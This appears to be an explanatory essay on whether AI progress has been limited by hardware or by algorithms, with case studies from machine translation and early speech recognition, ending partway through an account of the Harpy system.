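# The track record of claims that AI is held back by hardware rather than algorithms

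## What it means to say that hardware is the obstacle

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system combines physical equipment with a method, and since the 1950s researchers and companies have disagreed about which was missing when a machine could not do a task such as translating a letter, recognising a face or driving a car. Some said the machine needed more memory, faster processors, special chips, better sensors or a better body. Others said existing machines were good enough, but nobody had yet found the right program. A laboratory that blames its equipment will buy more or wait, while one that blames its methods will look for new ones. The dispute also affects forecasts. Computer speed has risen fairly steadily for decades, so anyone who thinks speed is the obstacle can predict a date by extending the trend, but nobody can predict when a new idea will arrive that way.

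A *hardware claim* is a statement that AI cannot gain an ability until some physical component improves. A *sufficiency claim* is a statement that existing hardware is enough and only software is missing. An *algorithm* is the method a program follows, which for present-day systems includes how people build and train a model.

The same person can claim that one part of a computer is good enough for AI and that another part is the obstacle. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, told a panel discussion that the IBM 704, a room-sized computer of the 1950s, "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. He thought this was possible but doubted it. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports the remark, which treats the processor as sufficient and the memory as the obstacle.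 Minsky also bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, which was a fair question because a claim that the right program would be enough doesn't include a date. Both attitudes persisted. The roboticist Hans Moravec later used the growth of computing power to predict when intelligent machines would arrive, while John McCarthy, another founder, called for "conceptual breakthroughs".

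### The ways hardware can fall short

"The hardware is not good enough" can mean several things. The memory may be too small to hold the program and its data, or everything may fit but the answer comes too late, as when a car's computer takes a minute to detect a pedestrian. Before the 2000s, engineers usually measured processor speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. For AI, the more common unit is now the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures how much work a computation takes, and FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware does it.

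Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters, which a computer sets by working through a large body of examples. *Training compute* is the computation used to produce the model from data, and *running compute* is the computation needed each time somebody uses the finished model. The need for training creates a third possible shortage, because a machine can have plenty of compute to run a model but far too little to train it.

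Researchers also use compute to test ideas and work out what to train, which is called *experiment compute*. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, excludes this from training compute and counts only the final run. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, though its development as a whole probably took more.

The remaining shortages are in sensors and mechanical parts rather than computing. A robot may lack a sensor for something it has to measure, such as how hard it is gripping an egg, or its hands may be too clumsy for the job no matter how they are programmed.

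### Costly to train, cheap to run

Training a model and running it can require very different amounts of computation. Imagine a language model, a program that continues a text one word-piece at a time, with 100 million parameters. Suppose that producing one word-piece takes two operations per parameter, or 200 million FLOP, and that training takes six operations per parameter for each word-piece in the training text. If that text has 10 billion word-pieces, training takes 6 × 100 million × 10 billion, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

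An old computer that performs 100 million FLOP per second and has just enough memory for the parameters could run the finished model at one word-piece every two seconds, which is slow but usable. Training the model on it would take 6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,900 years. A thousand such computers, sharing the work perfectly, would need nearly two years for that single run. If the final run were only a tenth of all the computation used to find the recipe, they would need about 19 years in total. Someone who said in that computer's day that the ability had to wait for better hardware was therefore right about training the model, but not about running it.

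EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a real machine in this position, a late-1990s Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory. It ran a story-writing model of 260,000 parameters at 39 word-pieces a second and one of 15 million parameters at about one word-piece a second. For a model of a billion parameters, which was too big for the memory, the company estimated 0.0093 word-pieces a second, or nearly two minutes for each one. Far newer computers had trained all three models. The same gap exists at the top of the field. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced systems by a year or less.

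### Four tests of a hardware claim

To apply the *specification test*, we note what hardware a claim named, wait until it exists, and check whether AI has gained the predicted ability. If it hasn't, the named hardware was not enough for the methods then in use. If it has, we can conclude much less, because computers improve all the time and any ability that arrives late arrives on better machines, whatever delayed it. Minsky's remark about the 704 shows another weakness of the test. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than a 704, with an even greater advantage in memory, yet it came nowhere near human intelligence in broad areas. This refutes the view that the programs of 1961 needed only more room, but some unwritten program might still have been enough, and no amount of waiting for hardware could rule that out.

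The *slow-run test* can be done without waiting for new machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out at the same 1961 panel that a computer with enough memory can imitate any other machine, only more slowly. So if a method lacks only speed, it should give right answers on today's computer when it runs overnight instead of for a second. If the answers are still wrong, a faster processor will only produce the same wrong answers sooner. But the test is impractical for a training run that would take 1,900 years, and it doesn't work for tasks with a deadline, such as a robot catching a ball. Slowness also hinders research, because a researcher who sees one result a month corrects mistakes far more slowly than one who sees a hundred a day. Shannon himself added the condition that somebody must be able to describe the other machine exactly, and nobody could do that for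 the brain.

The *old-machine test* instead checks whether hardware from the date of the claim could have run a method discovered later. Passing can mean little if the task is small. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a hobbyist trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on a PDP-11 minicomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. Training took about five minutes and reached perfect accuracy. But the task was to reverse a list of digits, which a line of ordinary code can do, so the result is no evidence that a PDP-11 could have trained a model to write prose.

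GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a harder case. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight put its training at roughly 10²¹ FLOP and calculated that it would have taken about 41 days on BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory that reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second by November 2005. By this estimate, the hardware was ready some thirteen years early, but the methods did not exist. Dynomight traces their absence back to hardware, arguing that as computation got cheaper, people could afford more experiments, the promising ones attracted more people and money, and better ideas followed. In 2005 nobody knew that such a model would justify 41 days on the world's fastest computer. A reader also questioned whether anyone at the time could have collected the 40 gigabytes of text that GPT-2 learned from.

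Price also complicates claims about hardware. AlexNet, the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, was trained on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, of a type on sale that year. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) calculated that 16 million GPUs of the same type could, under ideal conditions, have trained a model as big as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in three months. The chips alone would have cost about $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for those OpenAI actually used. Whether the hardware was available in 2012 depends on whether "available" means only that the chips existed or also that someone could afford enough of them.

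The largest omission from an old-machine calculation is usually the search for the method. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research spending on computation went into the final training of released models. The shares were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, which is also Chinese. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A calculation that counts only the final run can leave out most of the spending, and it assumes that people at the earlier date already knew which run to make.

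In the *remote-control test* for robots, a person operates the robot through its own sensors and motors. If the person can do the task, the body is good enough and the robot lacks whatever the person's brain supplied. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* describes a robot maker using the test to make sure that a hand can grasp a glass before anyone trains software to do it. One contributor to the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argued that because people can already make robots fold sheets and move boxes by remote control, a cheap algorithm that steered them equally well would soon put billions of robots to work. Others blamed fragile machinery or cost. The reply that most complicated the test was that hardware and software needs depend on each other, since excellent software could manage with cheap hardware, while mediocre software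 needs better sensors and grippers to make up for its mistakes.

In *Sure it can backflip* (The Good Men Project, 2019), the roboticist Amy LaViers rejects this inference. A colleague had told her that his robot could hold down a desk job if a person operated it. LaViers lists office tasks that she says robots would fail even then, such as folding a large sheet of paper in one try, picking a single clip out of a jar, and reaching a page that has slipped behind a desk, which a person can do because the shoulder blade slides and flesh gives a little. She argues from how bodies move and reports no trials, so these are predictions. But her list does show that success at one task doesn't establish that a robot can do another.

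Even an actual trial can overrate the robot. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a two-armed system for under $20,000 that a person can use to thread cable ties, insert memory chips into a computer and juggle a ping-pong ball. They made the robot's fingers see-through to give a good view of delicate work, so the operators were very likely watching with their own eyes, which are better than the webcams the robot relies on. A poor control interface produces the opposite error, a failure that looks like the robot's fault. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people steered a robot hand through delicate jobs, such as moving an egg into a bowl, with and without a device that let them feel the contact. The robot hand was the same in both conditions, so any difference in performance came from the interface.

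### Four verdicts, and a third candidate

Hardware was *needed and enough* if a known method began to work, unchanged, once a better machine arrived. In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank said something close to this about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions. They held that these programs rested largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical. Hardware was *needed but not enough* if the old machine could not have done the job and the new one also required a better method. Where hardware and better methods both contributed, researchers sometimes try to divide the credit using *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

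The new hardware was *not needed* if the method that eventually worked would have been practical to find, train and run on the old machine. A claim can also be *right about the date but wrong about the cause*. Suppose a forecaster calculates that processors will be fast enough for some task in a certain year. A program does the task that year, but thanks to a new method that would have run on a machine ten times slower. The forecaster's reasoning then deserves no credit for the correct date.

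The obstacle may also be a lack of data rather than hardware or algorithms. Alexander Wissner-Gross argues for this in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for Edge. He lists six well-known advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, and dates the algorithm and the dataset behind each. On average, the advance came about eighteen years after the algorithm and less than three years after the dataset. The contrast is suggestive, but he chose the six cases for their publicity and gave no dates for the hardware. People renew both processors and datasets every few years, so both would look recent whenever a breakthrough happened.

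Programs that detect faces in photographs succeeded around 2001 on modest processing power. In Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls three algorithms that performed about equally well. He thinks the breakthrough came from realising that the programs also had to learn from pictures without faces. Only one of the three algorithms now appears in textbooks, and Efros remarks that people prefer to credit their own cleverness.

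### How good the evidence is

That preference affects which cases survive. A correct prediction that a faster chip would help makes a dull story. People retell the boast that failed, or the "impossible" task that a clever program did on an old machine. No complete list of hardware claims in AI has turned up, and the nearest compilations cover related topics. For example, the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises a check of futurists' predictions in general, which Luu found to be mostly bad, though others judged them more favourably.

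Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and warned that they might be "a heavily biased sample", because most had been easy for the collectors to find. About 70% came from three groups of people. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992, and all three projected when computing power would reach an estimate of the brain's. Some famous quotations were also doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser called his search incomplete and non-systematic.

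Even authentic quotations can be impossible to score as right or wrong. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Readers can disagree about whether a chess computer fulfils it. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and later writers picked the hits or the misses to suit their arguments. Hardware claims share these faults. Minsky, for example, never said how much larger the 704's memory had to be. Individual cases can still establish that a certain kind of mistake happened, and how, but a percentage of hardware claims that came true would mostly reflect which claims people remembered.

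## Machine translation and the demand for larger memories

Unlike Minsky, two early researchers on machine translation quantified the memory they lacked. One was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose *Machine Translation* (1953) called accurate translation without human help "out of the question in the near future". He thought it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or some combination of the two. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes.

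Bar-Hillel thought a plain mechanical dictionary would need far less memory. It would print every English meaning of each German word and leave a human editor to choose. The machine would have to hold one or two million entries, or hundreds of millions of bits, and find each entry within tenths of a second. He called this a serious engineering problem but was certain engineers could solve it. The editor's job looked harder, because what the machine might print for an ordinary German sentence about microscopes allowed some 50,000 combinations before he counted the prepositions.

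### King's billion bits

Four years later, Gilbert King of the International Telemeter Corporation drew up a full specification in *The Requirements Of Lexical Storage* (King, 1957). He estimated that the leading nations published 3 million pages a year, or a billion words. A working year has about 10 million seconds, so a machine would have to translate 100 words a second to keep up, which left 10 milliseconds to find each word.

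King then worked out the size of the store. A dictionary lists some 60,000 words, but he wanted a separate entry for every inflected form, because endings carry clues to the grammar, and this raised the total to about a million. Entries at the time averaged 250 bits, but he allowed 1,000 to make room for the extra information that better translation would need. The store would therefore hold 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He also wanted the machine to read an entry in a tenth of the time it took to find it, which meant reading a million bits a second. Another store of about the same size would supply the English words.

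Between the two stores, a small fast memory would hold the entries for one sentence while the machine worked out which meanings applied. The French word "le", for example, means "the" before a noun and "it" before a verb. King gave nouns one label, verbs another and "le" both, so the machine could choose the right meaning by finding the label that "le" shared with the next word. He estimated that a sentence might need 10,000 logical operations. Existing fast memories allowed about 20,000 basic steps in the fifth of a second available for a 20-word sentence, so he did not see the fast memory as an obstacle.

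The large store was still missing. King wrote, "No hardware yet exists to carry out Mechanical Translation in real time". He had already said that translation was possible, "probably to as high a degree of refinement as we wish". Few hardware claims are as complete as this one, because King took the method for granted, named the missing component and gave the size and speed it needed.

### The Air Force's glass disc

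King moved to IBM, where he directed work on a store of this kind for the US Air Force. IBM's *Final Report on Computer Set AN/GSQ-16 (XW-1)* (1959) describes a glass disc ten inches across, with 30 million bits photographed onto a ring about a third of an inch wide. Each bit took up two squares, one clear and one black, and their order distinguished a 0 from a 1. The disc spun 1,400 times a minute. A cathode-ray tube on one side shone a spot of light through it, and a detector on the other side registered the flicker.

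A typist entered the Russian text on a keyboard that punched paper tape. The machine treated the letters of each word as one long binary number and compared it with the dictionary entries, which lay on the disc in numerical order along 700 circular tracks. If the number was higher than the entry under the spot of light, the spot jumped to the next track, and if it was lower, the spot jumped back. These jumps were fast because the machine only had to deflect the electron beam in the tube. Once the spot had just overshot the number, it stayed on one track while every entry there passed beneath it. Longer phrases came before shorter ones, so the machine found "time constant" before "time". An electric typewriter printed the English, and it printed words missing from the dictionary in Roman letters and red ink.

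The Air Force had chosen to use a large memory in place of analysis. In *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I*, Shiner explains that storing every inflected form required more than ten times as many entries but meant the machine did not have to split words into stems and endings. He also expected optical storage to cost a twentieth of a cent per translated word, compared with a quarter of a cent for magnetic tape.

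At 3 × 10⁷ bits, the disc had about a thirtieth of the capacity King wanted. It took an average of 35 milliseconds to find an entry instead of 10, and could look up 30 words a second instead of 100, although the typewriters were even slower. IBM expected "straightforward development work" to make up the difference.

King agreed. His 1960 paper *Functions Required of a Translation System* lists the functions of a translating machine and the state of each. It marks the very large fast memory "In operation", semantic analysis (choosing words by their meaning) "Problem not yet formulated", and pronouns "Unsolvable (?)". King nevertheless gave semantic analysis the lowest priority because, he argued, readers can usually guess. His samples include "Who not know magnetic sound recorder?", which a reader can work out, but also "Horse" for the surname Cohen.

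### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had meanwhile stopped thinking of the problem in terms of storage. His argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) relied on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have different words for the two. Every reader knows at once that the sentence means the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could tell.

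The usual answer at the time was to look at more surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that enough words on either side would settle any word's meaning. Bar-Hillel said the machine would still fail even with enough memory to hold the whole paragraph or book, along with a program for using it. Readers choose the playpen because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story never mentions.

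Bar-Hillel's colleagues replied that somebody could put such knowledge into the machine. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". His reason applies to a memory of any size. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work these facts out when they need them. He conceded that a machine might do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw the right inferences on the right occasions.

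Bar-Hillel's argument was a better diagnosis than King's. It explains why a larger dictionary would not help, since a machine can store both meanings of "pen" and still have no way to choose between them. But it is a weak proof of impossibility, because it generalizes from the programs Bar-Hillel knew to all the programs anyone could write. His practical advice didn't depend on that generalization. He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but argued that as long as some occurred, a reliable translation service would need a human editor.

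### What the Air Force got

By February 1964 the Air Force had an improved machine, the Mark II, in full operation, translating about 100,000 Russian words a working day. That year the government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge whether such work was worth paying for. John Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, chaired the committee.

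ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints a sample of the Air Force output, from an article on space biology. The machine translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A list of plant seeds included "onion/bow", because one Russian word means both. The dictionary evidently contained the right word, but the machine could not rule out "bow" in a list of seeds. Bar-Hillel had described this problem but expected it to be rare in this kind of text.

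The committee also cited tests in which people who read raw machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In the earth sciences the figures were 16%, 21% and 25%. Editing reduced these losses but did not eliminate them, and it took time. The average document spent 109 days in the system. Editing the text and reassembling pages with their figures made up 71% of the cost, so a faster memory could have saved very little. The edited translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

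ALPAC concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and that the government had no shortage of translators anyway. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, defends some of the systems. The committee compared their output on unprepared text with that of a 1954 demonstration that could handle only hand-picked sentences, and two of the four systems it sampled were still prototypes. But Hutchins accepts that the quality was poor. He also estimates that perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's machine translation grants paid for computer equipment. If so, much of the money went to hardware because people believed hardware was the obstacle.

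The report ended large-scale American funding for about twenty years, but some use of the machines continued. Lehmann and Stachowitz report in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that scientists at Euratom, the European nuclear agency, always chose the machine when given a choice between a machine translation overnight and a human one in two weeks.

### When the memory arrived

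Lehmann and Stachowitz wrote for the same Air Force laboratory that had sponsored the glass disc. By 1971 they reported that storage devices had improved so much that computers "no longer pose major problems in machine translation". The specialists they consulted agreed that the remaining problem was language. Speed had been a nuisance only a few years earlier, when their own computer at the University of Texas needed all night to translate a few sentences. But researchers had also tried rules for recovering the underlying structure of a sentence, and these failed because they produced too many structures, some of them wrong. More computing time would not have fixed this. Lehmann and Stachowitz expected quality translations "in the near future", which also proved mistaken.

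King's exact figures took longer to reach. He had asked for 125 million bytes, and Brown, Cocke and colleagues noted in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990) that computers by then had "hundreds of millions of bytes of storage". By the late 1990s a home computer such as EXO Labs' Pentium II could meet his specification in its 128 megabytes of main memory, where finding an item takes far less than 10 milliseconds.

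In 1997 the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a free web translation service built on a program called SYSTRAN. Hutchins traces SYSTRAN back to one of the systems whose output ALPAC had printed. People used Babel Fish to get the gist of a page, but its output was not good enough to publish unedited. The claim therefore fails the specification test, because the store that King described had become cheap without bringing the accurate, readable translations he expected from it.

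### Learning from translated text

The method that broke the deadlock came from IBM again, and it used no hand-written dictionary. To translate a French sentence *T*, Brown and colleagues looked for the English sentence *S* that was most probable given *T*. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, turns this into a search for the *S* that gives the largest value of

Pr(*S*) × Pr(*T* | *S*).

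The first factor measures how likely *S* is to occur in English. The program estimated it by counting which words follow which in a large body of text. The second factor measures how likely a translator would be to turn *S* into *T*. To calculate it, the program needed estimates of how many French words each English word tends to become, which words those are, and where they go in the sentence.

The program learned which French words matched which English ones without being given any examples of matched words. It used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both languages. At first it treated every match as equally likely. It then worked out which matches best explained the sentence pairs, used them to improve its estimates, and repeated the process. It learned, for example, that "hear" usually corresponds to "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear,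 hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!".

The first translation experiment was small. It used the 1,000 most common English words and 117,000 sentence pairs to set 17 million parameters. The program translated 48% of 73 new sentences acceptably. Correcting its mistakes took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing all the translations from scratch.

Weaver had suggested a statistical approach in 1949. Other researchers had raised theoretical objections, but Brown and colleagues believed that the true obstacles over the next forty years were "the relative impotence of the available computers and the dearth of machine-readable text". Computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950, so a calculation that took an hour in 1990 would have taken eleven years in Weaver's day, and estimating millions of parameters takes many such calculations. This hardware claim was made in hindsight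 and concerns speed. Memory was less of a difficulty, because 17 million parameters at 32 bits each come to 5.4 × 10⁸ bits, about half of what King had asked for.

The shortage of text is less convincing as an independent obstacle. In 1964 the Air Force spent $4.10 per 1,000 words to type and prepare text for its machine. At that price, the 12 million English words that Brown and colleagues used for learning word order would have cost about $50,000. Their full collection, 100 million English words and the corresponding French, would have cost roughly $800,000. ALPAC put total government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million, so the money was available, but nobody had a reason to spend it on collecting text.

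According to Wilks (1993), King himself proposed in 1956 to use the statistics of successive words for translation, but reported virtually no experiments. Sharman (1990) adds that linguists abandoned word counting after Noam Chomsky's work of the 1950s. The slow computers of the time would have made it hard to prove them wrong.

In 1993 Brown and three colleagues published the full mathematics of statistical machine translation as a series of five increasingly complex models. Their summary, which appears in History of Information's *Peter F. Brown & Colleagues at IBM Reintroduce Statistical Machine Translation*, begins with the availability of large bilingual collections. The main online translation services used later versions of the method, which translated short phrases instead of single words, until the mid-2010s.

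### Neural translation

Statistical systems counted words and phrases, so what they learned about "cat" did not help them translate "kitten". Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to read a whole English sentence and then write its French translation one word at a time. Training used 12 million sentence pairs and took ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. A group of these networks scored 34.8 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system.

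The network had to encode each sentence as a list of numbers of fixed length, which made long sentences difficult. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a method they called *attention*, which let the program use the whole original sentence at each step of the translation and give the most weight to the words that mattered for the next choice. Google began using a large translation system with attention in 2016. Its engineers trained the English–French version for about six days on 96 GPUs, and reported that in human comparisons neural translation cut errors by some 60% on average.

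In 2017 another Google team published the transformer, which relies almost entirely on attention. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which suits a GPU. Its larger version scored 41.8 on English–French after about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. Google's 2016 system had scored 39.9 after about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, six times as much. The transformer translated better with less computation, though it owed part of its success to the design of the chips.

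The smaller version of the transformer took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. An IBM 704, at some 12,000 additions a second, would have needed around 9 million years. BlueGene/L, the 2005 supercomputer in dynomight's calculation, could in principle have done it in three and a half hours, and a machine a thousandth as fast in about five months. So for at least a decade before 2017, only the method was missing. In 1957 the hardware was missing too, and it would have needed processing speed on a scale that King had no reason to consider.

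### Language models as translators

General-purpose language models have since overtaken most programs built only to translate. The change shows in the titles of reports from the field's main annual comparison, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2023 title described large language models as "Here but Not Quite There Yet", and the 2024 title described translation as "Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems across 30 language pairs, with human judges for half of the pairs, and its subtitle calls for an end to easy tests.

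One entry in the 2026 round was an automatic judge that ranked the competing translations in 21 language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that human translations corrected in a second pass ranked first on average. Translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle, at about 13th on average, while GPT 5.5 and other strong general-purpose systems were consistently near the top. The judge may simply favor polished text, a question its designers left to human evaluators. However, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks, language models agree with human raters as well as the raters agree with one another.

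Extra computation still helps, including after training. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write a series of candidate translations for each passage and then compare them in pairs, as in a tournament. On the previous year's test, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately, but it multiplies the compute needed to translate each passage.

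Specialist vocabulary remains a weakness. In a 2026 contest on Turkish translations of English scientific texts, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task beat the much larger GPT-5.2 at correcting drafts. Even so, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), the models fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology. Colliander (2026) notes in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that the more natural a translation sounds, the harder it is to notice an error that matters.

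Colliander also gives Google's figure for the use of its translation service, about a trillion words a month. That is 12,000 times the rate King wanted in order to keep up with the world's presses.

Current models interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example. Their training data probably included discussions of this famous sentence, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind, so an "imaginable program" did exist. It acquired its knowledge of boxes and pens from text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel's earlier statement was more accurate. In 1953 he had asked for trillions of bits, or learning, or both. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 8 trillion bits, and all of its parameter values are learned.

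### A modern translator in King's store

Useful translation does not always take trillions of bits. The Firefox browser can translate web pages on the user's computer, without an internet connection, using a small neural network for each direction of translation. One of the smaller networks has about 17 million parameters at one byte each, so its main file takes up roughly 17 megabytes, or 1.4 × 10⁸ bits. King's store could have held seven such files, and the Air Force's disc about a fifth of one.

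King therefore asked for more memory than a good translator needs, but he allowed far too little processing. At two operations per parameter for each word-piece, a 20-word sentence of about 25 word-pieces takes 8.5 × 10⁸ operations, about 40,000 times the 20,000 basic steps King had budgeted. An IBM 704 with his store attached would have taken about 20 hours to translate it. At the speed EXO Labs measured for a model of nearly this size, the Pentium II could have finished in half a minute, which is slow but good enough for translating a letter.

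Training takes far more computation. If the network learns from 5 billion word-pieces, and each takes six operations per parameter, training needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take a 704 more than a million years. That figure leaves out most of the work, because developers train such small networks to imitate the output of much larger ones. Training the larger transformer of 2017 alone took some 45 times as much computation. King's specification makes no allowance for training, because he expected people to write the dictionary.

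## Speech recognition and processor speed

The first speech recognizers were circuits rather than programs. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021) describes Audrey, which Bell Labs built in 1952 with a six-foot rack of electronics. It recognized the digits zero to nine with 90% accuracy, but only when its inventor spoke them. In 1967 Science News was still reporting on "promising hardware", an IBM device that recognized the words one through nine. By then, other researchers were writing recognition programs for general-purpose computers. Those programs also did poorly, and around 1970 two influential documents gave very different accounts of what the programs needed.

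### Pierce's letter and the 100 MIPS machine

John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, published "Whither Speech Recognition?" in 1969 as a letter to an acoustics journal. "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away," he wrote in the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in slides. His argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about translation. He thought listeners know roughly what a conversation is about and guess much of what they fail to hear, rather than identifying every sound and assembling the sounds into words. Furui (2015), a Japanese retrospective also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, repeats Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that no machine could type whatever people said to it unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

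He also thought the research was bad science, because people built recognizers without establishing anything later researchers could rely on. Neither complaint was about processors. According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for some years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell proposed a five-year program to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US military. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints the program's targets. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech (speech without pauses between words) from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It should have a 1,000-word vocabulary, an artificial grammar and a narrow task, and misunderstand fewer than 10%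 of sentences. Processing could take "a few times real time" on a computer executing 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS).

Newell's group assumed a far faster computer than the researchers had. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, who took part in the program, converted the target into about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The group did not expect speed alone to be enough. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that it also wanted programs to use six levels of knowledge, from raw sound up to meaning.

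Turn's (1974) report for the agency, *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, described limits in both algorithms and hardware. Turn listed incomplete knowledge of language, poor techniques for analyzing sound and "the need for large amounts of digital processing", without ranking them. He expected economical systems within a few years. Such systems were attractive because talking is faster than typing. By his figures, people speak spontaneously at 2 to 3.6 words a second, while an inexperienced typist manages 0.2 to 0.4.

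### How Harpy met the targets

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in September 1976, was the only system that clearly met ARPA's targets. Lowerre explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, that it grew out of a comparison of two earlier programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Hearsay-I pursued the most promising guess first. James Baker's Dragon put every allowed sentence into a single network and compared all the routes through it with the sound. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that over a range of tasks Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69%, but Dragon took 5 to 10 times as long. Harpy used a network like Dragon's but ignored most of it during the search.

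A separate program had to build Harpy's network before Harpy could recognize speech. The program laid out the grammar as words joined by arrows, so that "please" might lead to "help" or "show", and "show" to "me" or "us". It then replaced each word with a smaller network of possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where words meet. For a vocabulary of 1,011 words, used to search a collection of documents, the network had 15,000 points, each standing for a speech sound, and took 13 hours of computer time to build. Each route from the start of the network to the end was a sentence, and Harpy could recognize only those sentences.

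Harpy cut the sound of a spoken question into short segments and processed them in order. At each segment it had a list of possible routes through its network, each with a score for how well it had matched the sound so far. It extended every route to the points that could come next, added the score for the new segment, and dropped any route that had fallen too far behind the best. This method is called *beam search*. The search was fast when one route was well ahead, because few others remained, but an unclear sound left many routes to follow. Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of the network with the sound.

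Harpy's builders tested it on 184 sentences from three men and two women, after adjusting it to each speaker with 20 training sentences. It misunderstood 5% of the test sentences. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), by the research program's steering committee, put sentence accuracy at 91%. The two figures probably differ because a sentence with a wrong word can still produce the right search.

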